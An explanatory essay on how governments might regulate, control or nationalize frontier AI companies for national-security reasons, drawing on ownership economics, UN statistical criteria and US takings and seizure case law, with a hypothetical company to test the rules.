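# National Security and the Line Between Regulating and Nationalizing AI

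## What separates regulating a company from nationalizing it?

Regulation and nationalization are two ways for a state to make a private company serve public ends. When a state regulates a company, it sets binding rules on what the company may or must do, but the owners keep the company, its profits and every decision the rules leave open. When a state nationalizes a company, it takes ownership and control of the company or its assets. State ownership is common. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* counts 126 state-owned enterprises among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000, and 86 of the 126 are Chinese. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, though, companies in which the public sector holds more than a quarter of the shares make up only about 2% of stock-market value. Governments there mostly influence companies by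 other means, some of which are neither clearly regulation nor clearly nationalization.

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training runs vast quantities of text and other data through specialized chips to produce a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model. The chips that supply computing power, or "compute", are expensive and bulky and use a lot of electricity, so a government can count them, ration them and find the building that houses them. The weights, by contrast, are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

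Governments treat these models as a security matter chiefly because of what the models could do for an attacker. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender fix them or an intruder exploit them. Anthropic thought its Mythos model dangerous enough in this respect to withhold it from general release and give it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review. The essay also cites reports of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, using Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese networks. A model that coaches its user through laboratory work could make a biological weapon easier to build, and armed forces want models for planning, targeting and logistics. A rival state that steals a model's weights gets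 its capabilities without paying for the training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help.

### What an owner has

Owning a company sounds like a single thing. It is really a bundle of rights, and a state can take them one at a time. Five matter most here:

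- to decide what the company makes (for an AI company, which models it trains and when it releases them);
- to appoint the managers;
- to choose the customers, which includes turning one away;
- to keep the profit;
- to sell the business or close it.

Ordinary regulation limits every one of these rights. Export controls rule out some customers, taxes take part of the profit, competition authorities block sales of companies, and safety agencies keep products off the market. A drug maker needs approval for each drug, but nobody calls it a state enterprise. Counting the rights a government has limited therefore can't separate regulation from nationalization, because nearly every large company would count as partly nationalized.

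Economists have a better criterion. Grossman and Hart (1986) developed it in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* to explain why one firm ever buys another when it could simply sign a contract with it. No contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then wants a second run that the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call the rights listed in a contract "specific rights" and all others "residual rights", and they define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. They add that ownership is never absolute. For example, a firm still owns a machine that it has pledged as collateral, even though it may need the lender's permission to sell it.

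Each regulation gives the state a specific right over a company. However many regulations there are, the owners still decide whatever the rules don't cover. Nationalization gives the state those remaining decisions too, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Grossman and Hart also show why it matters who holds the remainder. Their model has two managers and two dates. At the first date, manager *i* makes an investment *a*ᵢ that no contract can specify, such as the effort of building a firm that runs well. At the second date, production decisions *q*₁ and *q*₂ must be made, which were too complicated to specify beforehand. Manager *i*'s benefit is *B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)], where φᵢ captures how both firms' decisions affect that manager. Whoever owns firm *i* chooses *q*ᵢ if the two sides fail to agree. Because they can bargain freely at the second date, they reach the efficient decisions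 regardless of who owns each firm. But ownership changes how they split the gains, and a manager who foresees the split adjusts the initial investment. Every allocation of ownership therefore distorts somebody's investment, and the best allocation is the one that distorts investment least.

A government that wants to own an AI company purely for security needs the right to lock up the weights, but ownership also gives it the right to redirect research, change prices and cancel products. Grossman and Hart think an owner can't make a binding promise to leave those decisions alone, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could list in advance. Researchers who expect interference may put in less effort or leave. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and a model of two private managers bargaining can't settle it for a government and a laboratory.

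The analogy breaks down in an important way because the publisher cannot add a clause to the contract after signing it, whereas a legislature can add rules whenever it likes. Its power is subject to constitutional limits, such as the American duty to pay for property that the state takes, but it can still take over the owners' decisions one by one, without buying a share, until so few are left that ownership means little.

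### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as nearly the same thing, but people who have to classify real companies need to distinguish them. The UN Statistics Division publishes the manual countries use to compile their national accounts, and the draft chapter on institutions in its 2025 edition separates the two. Under that draft, shareholders own a corporation in proportion to their shares, while control is the ability to set its key financial and operating policies. A government can therefore control a company without running it from day to day or second-guessing its engineers.

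The draft lists eight signs of government control, several of which don't require the government to own shares. The first is majority voting power. The government may also have the power to appoint or remove most of the board, or the chief executive, or it may dominate the committees that set policy. It may hold a special "golden share" with a veto over named decisions, though the draft says this doesn't prove control by itself. It may regulate so tightly that it effectively dictates how the company does business, buy everything the company sells, or lend it money on conditions that no ordinary bank would impose on a healthy borrower.

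If The Cairo Review's account is right, China is the fullest case of control without ownership. Beijing can use party channels, model registration, procurement, and influence over who gets computing power to make a private laboratory serve national purposes without changing who owns it. An American version is conceivable. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president put defense orders first and direct industrial resources. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that it might allow the government to compel contracts and absorb so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, though the companies would remain private on paper. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

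A government power to block a company's decisions is much more limited than nationalization. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government have authority to block training runs or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. The request is striking because his own company would be subject to these rules. But a veto would only let officials reject Anthropic's plans, not make plans for it, and the company would still choose its employees and customers and keep the money it earned.

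Ownership can also come without control. The OECD puts public-sector holdings in American listed companies at about $1.6 trillion, most of it held by public pension funds and foreign states' investment funds. Nobody describes these companies as nationalized. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a separate public fund hold small, non-voting stakes in AI companies, with no power over what models may say. He mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5% stake. A stake on Kalash's terms would give the public part of the profit without changing who makes the company's decisions.

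A regulator can punish a company from the outside, but a state that also owns the company bears the cost of any fine and is implicated in any scandal. The OECD therefore recommends that governments separate the roles of regulator and owner.

### Soft nationalization

The best-known attempt to name the territory between rules and takeover is by Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They were answering predictions of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a single state program that would swallow the companies. They thought that unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds, and expected Washington to tighten its grip by degrees as its security worries grew. "Soft nationalization" is their term for this process, in which a government increases its control over an industry through a wide range of measures and may reach its goals without full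 ownership. They sort the measures into thirteen groups under four heads:

- Management. Oversight runs from monitoring to officials permanently stationed in the company. Government management covers advisers, joint committees, board seats and a say over executives. Joint projects start with single contracts and end with merging laboratories into a federal agency.
- Operations. Here the state limits what companies develop, which customers they serve, what uses they allow, and how much computing power they may have.
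- Security. The groups are rules for personnel, control over research findings and intellectual property, cybersecurity requirements, and containment of the models themselves, for example by isolating them from outside networks or giving an agency an off switch.
- Money. The state can buy shares, from a minority holding up to the whole company, or it can single out AI companies for special taxes and caps on profit.

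The measures in each group range from mild to drastic. Limits on development, for example, range from requiring companies to report large training runs to banning such runs. Cheng and Katzke expect governments to combine measures from several groups. One hypothetical scenario is set in 2029, after a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons. Without buying any company, the US government makes the companies commit substantial resources to military work, requires clearances for key researchers, restricts the export of research, puts its representatives on company boards and allocates advanced chips by permit.

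A reader commented on the post that the term "soft nationalization" is far too broad. The reader argued that government contracts and some kinds of oversight aren't nationalization of any sort, and that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone thinking the state has softly nationalized them. The authors' side agreed that the label fits many of the individual measures badly, especially monitoring and oversight, and defended it only as a way to get the general point across. The reader answered that a new term without a clear relation to regulation, industrial policy and nationalization would probably confuse more than it clarified, and that someone who would accept monitoring might oppose it if it were called soft nationalization.

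The objection seems plainly right about single measures. The UN Statistics Division agrees, and in its draft it tells statisticians not to count laws that apply to a whole industry as control of the companies in it. But the Division also accepts in that draft that several signs of control may add up to control even where no single sign would be enough, and the combined package in the 2029 scenario might well qualify as control.

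Because "nationalization" is used loosely, people can describe the same events differently. The Cairo Review holds that soft nationalization of American AI is "already underway", meaning such things as testing arrangements, classified work and government procurement. Kalash drops the word "soft" and writes that if nationalization begins with stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes, then the nationalization of AI has already begun. On those facts, a statistician working from the UN draft would list the same companies as private. All three could have their facts right, because they use the word for different amounts of state power. The Cairo Review itself concedes that "nationalization" can obscure the more exact questions of who holds the weights, who may release a model and who has the final say.

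### Keeping the weights from spies

Suppose a government wants to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing a company's model weights. In increasing order of strength, it could require reports, set security standards, vet the staff, station inspectors on site, take a seat on the board, or seize the company. To show which measures transfer rights, the table lists who holds each right after each measure is taken on its own.

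| Measure | Decide what is made | Appoint managers | Choose customers | Keep the profit | Sell or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Owners | Owners | Owners | Owners | Owners |
| Security standards | Owners, but the state sets how they store weights | Owners | Owners, but customers may get no copy of the weights | Owners, after paying for the security | Owners, if the buyer meets the standards |
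| Staff clearances | Owners | Owners, but the state can refuse people access | Owners | Owners | Owners, if the new managers get clearance |
| Resident inspectors | Owners | Owners | Owners | Owners | Owners |
| One government board seat | Owners' directors, with one state vote | Owners' directors, with one state vote | Owners' directors, with one state vote | Owners | Owners, with a state voice on the board |
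| Seizure of the whole company | State | State | State | State | State |

Reporting has an American precedent in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The order gave the government information but no power to make decisions for the companies. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it never required them to run any particular test, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

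Security standards take some control away from companies. A strict rule against copies of a model's weights leaving the building, for example, would end the practice of publishing weights for anyone to download, along with the business models that depend on it. But the state's right covers only how that one file is stored and moved, and the company can still train whatever it likes.

Security clearances can give the government a veto over a company's top appointments, even if no statute mentions one. If nobody may access the model weights without government approval, a chief executive who fails the vetting can hardly run the company. The UN Statistics Division treats a veto over proposed board members as a possible form of control where it influences the choice. Whether clearances work that way depends on how officials use them. Officials would be choosing the management if they refused every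 candidate who disagreed with the Defense Department about military contracts, but not if they occasionally refused an applicant on evidence of foreign ties.

Resident inspectors are the reverse case. Cheng and Katzke take the model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American nuclear plants. Having an official on site every day must feel more intrusive than filling in a clearance form, but an inspector who only watches and reports takes no decisions away from the owners. The table therefore has the same entries for resident inspectors as for reporting duties. How much a measure annoys a company is separate from how much control it transfers, and people in the industry who complain of creeping nationalization sometimes mean only that a rule is annoying.

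A government board seat differs in kind from regulation, even though one vote out of nine or ten changes few outcomes. It gives the government a small share of the residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever no rule covers. The government's director would vote on the chief executive, the next product and the price of a subscription, none of which concerns espionage. One seat falls well short of control, but a majority of seats would be control, even if private investors still owned all the stock.

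Seizing a company transfers everything it has to the government at once. A government could also seize only the model weights and leave the company its staff, chips and name, but that would still be nationalizing an asset. Neither kind of seizure would by itself make spying harder. The government would still have to impose the same storage rules, vet the same employees and post the same guards as a regulator would have. If officials could have required all that by law, the change of ownership gives them new powers only over other things.

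### A practical test

Three questions sort most cases.

1. When something comes up that no rule, contract or order covers, who decides? If the company's own directors and managers decide, the state is regulating, however heavily. If officials decide, or directors whom officials chose and can dismiss, the state has control.
2. Who owns the company or the asset? State control together with state ownership is nationalization. State control over a company whose shares stay in private hands is control without ownership. State shares without control are an investment.
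3. If the first answer is unclear, how does the state use its power in practice? Rules for a whole class of companies point toward regulation, and orders to a single company point toward control. So does a power to command, where a regulator could only refuse. A company that can turn down the government's business and survive is still its own master. Powers that a government can use only in a war or a disaster generally don't count, since the UN Statistics Division judges a company by what the government can do in normal conditions.

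Amodei's proposed power to block training runs and releases counts as regulation because it would apply to all frontier companies by law, give the government only a right to refuse, and leave other decisions to private boards. That could change without a new statute. If officials kept refusing until a company trained the particular model they had in mind, they would be giving orders, and the board would no longer be deciding what to train.

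## Where does American law draw the line?

American courts have no test for nationalization. Instead, they ask whether the government has taken someone's property under the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". A taking is an acquisition or restriction of property for which the government must pay the owner. If the government owes nothing, it has only regulated for the purposes of this clause.

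The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but it prevents very few takings. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes how much room judges leave the government to decide what counts as a public use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), for example, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a city could take private land and transfer it to other private parties under an economic development plan. After that decision, a court would be very unlikely to rule that keeping a dangerous model away from foreign spies isn't a public use.

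The government can file a formal case to take property, and by doing so it essentially concedes that it owes something. Or it can act and deny that it has taken anything, which leaves the owner to sue, usually in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order officials to stop, so an AI company that won there would be paid, but the government would keep what it took.

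### Taking a thing and restricting its use

The government automatically owes payment when it acquires property for itself or for someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a 1937 farm law, a committee chosen by the Secretary of Agriculture could make growers set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge, to steady the market. In 2002–2003 it demanded 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne turned the government's trucks away, and the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took, even though growers kept a claim on any net proceeds from their sale. It also held that movable goods get no less protection than land, so the government has to pay for a car it takes just as it has to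 pay for a house.

The Hornes conceded, though, that the government could have banned the sale of the same raisins without automatically owing them compensation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, was baffled that they could concede this and still object to the set-aside. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a seizure and a limit on production may cost a grower the same, but that the Constitution restricts a government's means as well as its ends. Sotomayor's objection is hard to answer on economic grounds, but Roberts's rule is the law, and it matters a great deal for AI because officials worried about a model could either ban it or seize it.

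The automatic rule applies to more than objects. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices held that this was a taking because it took the farmers' right to keep people out, even though the organizers took no crops and left each day. The limited hours affected only how much compensation the state owed.

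In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the Supreme Court held that requiring farms to admit union organizers was a taking. It added that health and safety inspections generally won't be takings, partly because the government may require access as a condition of certain benefits, such as a permit. That reasoning might cover an inspector stationed at an AI company, but it depends on what counts as a benefit. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had accepted a requirement to set aside part of their crop in exchange for being allowed to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling one's own produce is an ordinary use of property, not a government benefit, and distinguished it from a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. An AI company will presumably ask a court one day to decide whether training a frontier model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticide.

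When the government restricts what owners may do with their property but acquires none of it, owners can win a takings claim in two ways. The first is to show a total loss of value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building houses there. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that eliminates all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. In the same opinion, the Court warned owners of movable property that new rules might make it worthless. An AI company therefore can't count on *Lucas*, even if a ban makes its model worthless.

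Everyone else faces the balancing test of *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put an office tower on top of it and the city's landmarks commission refused. The Court weighed three factors:

- how much the rule cost the owner;
- how far it upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested;
- the character of the government's action, meaning roughly whether it resembled a seizure or a general adjustment of burdens for the common good.

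The railroad lost because it could keep running the terminal as before and earn a reasonable return. FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* notes that the Court has never developed a set formula for where regulation ends and a taking begins. Owners seldom win under this test.

### Are secrets and weights property?

Model weights are less obviously property than physical goods such as raisins. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why the usual forms of intellectual property fit them badly. Copyright requires a human author, but weights are produced by a mathematical process. Patents cover inventions specific enough to define, while most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. That leaves trade secrets, which are valuable information that the owner keeps confidential. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection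 once the information is widely known.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to send test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Monsanto objected when the agency used its data to evaluate competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the takings clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. But whether the agency had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on the statute in force when Monsanto submitted them. Before 1972 the statute contained no firm promise of secrecy. From 1972 to 1978 it guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets. From 1978 applicants had notice that the agency could use and disclose much of what they submitted. Monsanto could base a claim only on data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the guarantee gave it a reasonable expectation of confidentiality,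 which the government upset.

A legislature can therefore weaken future claims by not promising secrecy. Musser recommends that drafters of AI laws do this, though he reports that some scholars think it is unconstitutional to make a company give up its secrets in return for a licence.

There is little case law on this question. According to Musser, the Supreme Court hasn't heard another trade-secret taking case since 1984, and only one court has ever struck down an entire statute on this ground. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a secret completely, which makes it a total loss under *Lucas*. The other would have limited *Lucas* to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

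### A coal mine and some gold mines

Two cases from the Second World War show how much money can depend on whether the government seizes property or only restricts its use. On May 1, 1943, with a national coal strike under way or threatened, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered his Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the affected mines, including one owned by the Pewee Coal Company. Every mine had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!", and the managers had to agree to run the mines as the government's agents. The government returned Pewee's mine on October 12. The mine had lost $36,128.96 during those five months, and Pewee sued for the full amount.

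In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's seizure of Pewee's coal mine was a taking, but no majority agreed on how to decide what the government owed. Four justices, led by Hugo Black, thought that a government which takes over a business becomes its proprietor, with a right to the profits and a duty to bear the losses. Justice Stanley Reed would have charged the government only for losses that its own acts had caused, because he worried about what Black's rule would mean if the government had to take over a railroad that had been losing money for years. The other four thought that Pewee hadn't proved any loss that deserved compensation. The lower court had awarded Pewee $2,241.26, mostly for the cost of a wage increase that a federal board had ordered. Pewee received only that amount because it hadn't appealed for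 more.

The gold mines fared worse. In 1942 the country was short of skilled miners, mining machinery, and copper and other industrial metals. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, first gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. Then on October 8 it issued Order L-208, which gave gold mines it classed as nonessential seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. Small mines were exempt. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945, and the owners later sued for compensation for losing the right to mine gold during that time.

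The mine owners won in the lower court but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The majority reasoned mainly that the government never occupied or used the mines. It had no need for gold. It wanted machines and miners to go where they were needed for the war, and the order let owners decide whether to sell their equipment and miners decide where to work. Fewer miners than hoped moved to the copper mines, but the Court held that the Board's decision had been reasonable at the time. The majority also thought that temporary economic losses weighed little beside the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the effect on the owners was the same as if the government had occupied the mines.

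The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won, but they lost and it paid nothing. One small company's losses over five months can't be compared directly with a whole industry's over three years, but possession, not the size of the loss, decided both cases. A ban can cost an owner far more than a seizure without requiring the government to pay compensation. A government that only wants an activity to stop therefore has a financial reason to ban it rather than seize the property, while one that wants to use the property itself has to pay.

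*Central Eureka* is weaker support for a ban in peacetime, because the Court relied heavily on the war and on the order being temporary. A permanent peacetime ban would have to pass the *Penn Central* test without either factor in its favor.

### The steel seizure

Even when the government pays compensation, a seizure is lawful only if someone with the authority to order it has done so. The main case on that question came out of the Korean War. In April 1952, with the steelworkers' union about to strike, President Harry Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers for the government. The companies sued at once, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

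Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman could not point to a statute that authorized the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes when it rewrote the labor laws in 1947, but had decided against it. Truman's position as commander in chief also did not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The government had suggested that the companies could wait and claim money afterwards. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, so the companies got an injunction and got their mills back.

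Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories.

1. The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can give him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
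3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed three statutes that dealt with such emergencies in other ways, and Truman had followed none of them. By the same reasoning, a president who sent troops or officials to take over an AI company without a statute authorizing it would probably lose in court. The company would want to sue quickly for an injunction, because the Court of Federal Claims could award it only money.

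Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure of the steel mills with the Trump administration's acquisition of shares in companies that consented. Consent answers the objection in *Youngstown* that the government took property against the owner's wishes, but it doesn't show that an agency has legal authority to buy shares.

### Statutes that still let a president take possession

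One of the three statutes that Jackson mentioned, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still allows seizures. The act is now called the Military Selective Service Act, and the section appears in the U.S. Code under *Utilization of industry*. It applies in peace as well as war, but the president has to go through several steps.

Congress must first have authorized the purchase of some article or material exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons program. The president must then decide that national security requires prompt delivery, and an agency places an order with a company that makes the thing or could readily switch to making it. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait through 60 days of session, during which either house may block the order by resolution. (The Supreme Court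 struck down one-house vetoes of this sort in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so the power to block is doubtful.)

The president can use the power to seize only if a company refuses to put the order first, misses the deadline, delivers the wrong kind or quality, or refuses the price. The president can then take immediate possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company and operate it to produce what the government ordered. The owner is entitled to a fair rental. Anyone who willfully refuses to give the order priority or to fill it commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

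Two other statutes are for wartime. In war or when war is imminent, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section lets the president take over a plant that can make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces if its owner refuses to fill an order or won't charge a reasonable price. The U.S. Code's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* contains a similar power over factories equipped to build ships or war material for the Navy. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

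It is unclear how well the seizure statutes fit an AI company. A data center is surely a "facility". A set of model weights might be an "article", though the drafters of 1948 had manufactured goods in mind, and the word is a poorer fit for a continuing service such as answering an army's questions. The bigger problem is that taking possession of a building gives the government no right to the researchers who work in it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, argues that staying at the frontier depends on a small number of scarce researchers who can change employers whenever they like, so a model the government obtained by force would lose its edge within months. This is one insider's view, and the essay expressly avoids legal analysis, but it points to a gap in the seizure statutes, which were written for plants that kept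 their value when the managers left.

All three also stop short of nationalization. The government operates the plant during the seizure, but the owner keeps title to it. Two of the three expressly provide for rent to the owner.

### What changes when the state is the owner

The government needs Congress's approval to own a company outright. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may create or acquire a corporation to act as a federal agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. If Congress passed such a law and the government bought an AI company, the company would then operate under a different body of law.

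The Constitution would come first. It mostly restricts governments, so a private company may ban a customer for his opinions or refuse to print his advertisement. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) an artist, Michael Lebron, sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, because it had refused to display his political billboard at Pennsylvania Station in New York. The statute that set up Amtrak declared that it wasn't a government agency. The Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't escape the First Amendment by attaching a label. A corporation is part of the government for the purpose of constitutional rights when three conditions hold:

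- the government created it by special law;
- it did so to further governmental objectives;
- it keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

An AI company that the government bought from private investors doesn't obviously meet the first condition, though it might if Congress reorganized it by statute. The government's control must also be permanent. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that the government had controlled since 2008, was not a government actor because that control was in principle temporary. If the AI company did meet the test, a user whom it banned for criticizing the president could sue under the First Amendment. Its rules about what the model may discuss might also face a court challenge, and the government would probably argue that a state-owned model's output is the government's own speech.

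Public-records law reaches further. The Freedom of Information Act covers any "government controlled corporation" in the executive branch. The exemptions for trade secrets and classified information would probably keep the model weights secret, but they might not protect internal emails about a failed safety test.

Nationalization would change a company's liability, partly in its favor. People injured by a federal agency usually have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows no jury trial or punitive damages and exempts many policy decisions. Congress can allow broader suits, as it did against the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the Authority could be sued over its commercial activities much as a private utility could. Copyright liability would change more sharply. If a corporation that the government owns or controls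 infringes a copyright, the holder can sue only the United States, and only for money, so an author could no longer get a court order to stop the infringement, and taxpayers would pay the damages.

Federal purchasing rules apply to wholly owned government corporations when they spend money that Congress has appropriated. These corporations generally have to open contracts to competition, and losing bidders can file protests. That would be a difficult change for a company that now orders chips with a phone call. The company's staff would become federal employees unless Congress exempted them. They couldn't legally strike, and it could be a crime for them to work on a contract with a supplier whose shares they hold. The main federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year. At the frontier companies, according to jhallard, a top researcher may earn fifty times as much as a very good one.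 Congress could set other rules, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which pays its chief executive millions.

A temporary seizure has fewer of these effects. For example, Section 18 leaves state and federal safety and employment laws in force at a plant the government has taken over.

### One company, three orders

A hypothetical AI company, Lantern, has spent $2 billion on a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The government could respond with any of three orders.

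**Reporting the training run.** Congress requires every company above a certain size to tell the Commerce Department when it starts a large training run, and to send in its test results. The government takes no physical property and enters no building. Lantern loses some staff time, but far too little for a claim under *Penn Central* to succeed. Its only real argument rests on *Monsanto*. Lantern has a good claim if the report includes its training methods and the department passes them to rivals after promising not to.

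Requiring developers to describe their work in general terms is unlikely to cross the line. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law that makes developers publish high-level information about their training data. In March 2026, Musser reports, a federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI has appealed.

Suppose a statute lets officials forbid the release of models that fail a security test, and Lantern's model fails. Lantern now has a $2 billion model that it can't sell. *Horne* and *Cedar Point* don't help Lantern, because the government has acquired nothing. Lantern would argue under *Lucas* that the ban has made its property worthless. The government would reply that *Lucas* is about land, and that Lantern can still use the model to test its own software and train a safer successor.

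The *Penn Central* factors would then decide the case. The loss is very large, which favors Lantern. Its expectations are weaker than they look, because AI companies have warned for years that their products may be dangerous, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that officials should be able to block releases. The character of the order also favors the government if the order applies to every company and aims to prevent harm. *Central Eureka* supports the government too, so Lantern would most likely get no compensation. It might add a free-speech claim, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the litigation risks of licensing AI models, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights.

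This result could change if officials revised the order to forbid Lantern to sell to anyone except the Defense Department, at a price the department sets. The government would then be keeping the model for its own use, which the War Production Board never did with the gold. Lantern could argue with some force that the restriction amounts to an appropriation.

If Lantern must deliver the weights and delete its own copies, the government must pay for them, just as *Horne* requires it to pay for raisins it takes from growers. More probably, officials would demand a copy and let Lantern keep the original. The government would then argue that Lantern has lost nothing. Lantern would reply that a secret's value lies in keeping others out, and that the government is using for free something it would otherwise have had to license.

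Lantern seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided a case like it, and a judge might apply the more flexible *Monsanto* analysis instead of the automatic rule. The amount of compensation is also uncertain, because Lantern may have lost only a licence fee if the copy stays inside one agency, but most of the company's value if it leaks. If the president issued the order without a statute authorizing it, Lantern would go to an ordinary federal court, cite *Youngstown* and ask for an injunction before handing anything over.

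Lantern might well prefer to hand over a copy. It would keep its product and customers and could expect some payment, whereas the order to withhold the model could ruin the company without costing the government anything.

### The price of a full purchase

If the government takes a whole company, just compensation normally means its market value at the time of the taking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an official price, so the best guide is what investors offer. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in a funding round in February 2026. That figure is probably much too low now, given how fast OpenAI's valuation rose afterwards. Even so, the two valuations add up to nearly $1.8 trillion, about a quarter of annual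 federal spending. Google DeepMind has no separate valuation because it belongs to Alphabet.

A bare majority of the shares would cost about half as much and give the government control. But according to jhallard, frontier companies have signed contracts for computing power worth tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that they could keep raising money, and a new owner would inherit those contracts on top of the purchase price. That price would also include investors' hopes about future models, which depend on researchers who could resign right after the sale. If the threat of a takeover had already lowered the price, the owners would ask the court to ignore the drop, since courts generally try to exclude changes in value caused by the taking itself.

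Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cheaper route, in which the government would take 50% of the stock of major AI companies as a one-time tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a blog by mostly libertarian-leaning law professors, argues that this would still be taking property, just as taking half of a house would be. If calling it a tax were enough, the government could take anyone's home as a tax payable in land. The post also notes that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, which an ordinary tax doesn't transfer.

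That argument is strong against a law that makes companies surrender voting shares. It is weaker against a heavy cash tax, because courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking. Congress could set the rate so high that a company would offer shares to pay the tax, and a judge would then have to decide whether the owners had sold their stock or the government had taken it.

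## Why does the state own nuclear weapons work but not most arms makers?

The US government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear warheads and the plants that assemble them, but it buys fighters, missiles and warships from private companies. Both kinds of work involve national security, so that alone can't explain the difference. Much of the explanation is historical. By 1945 the Army owned almost everything nuclear in the country, so there was hardly any private nuclear industry to regulate. Gunmakers, shipyards and aircraft companies had been private businesses for decades, and the government could usually get what it wanted from them by contract.

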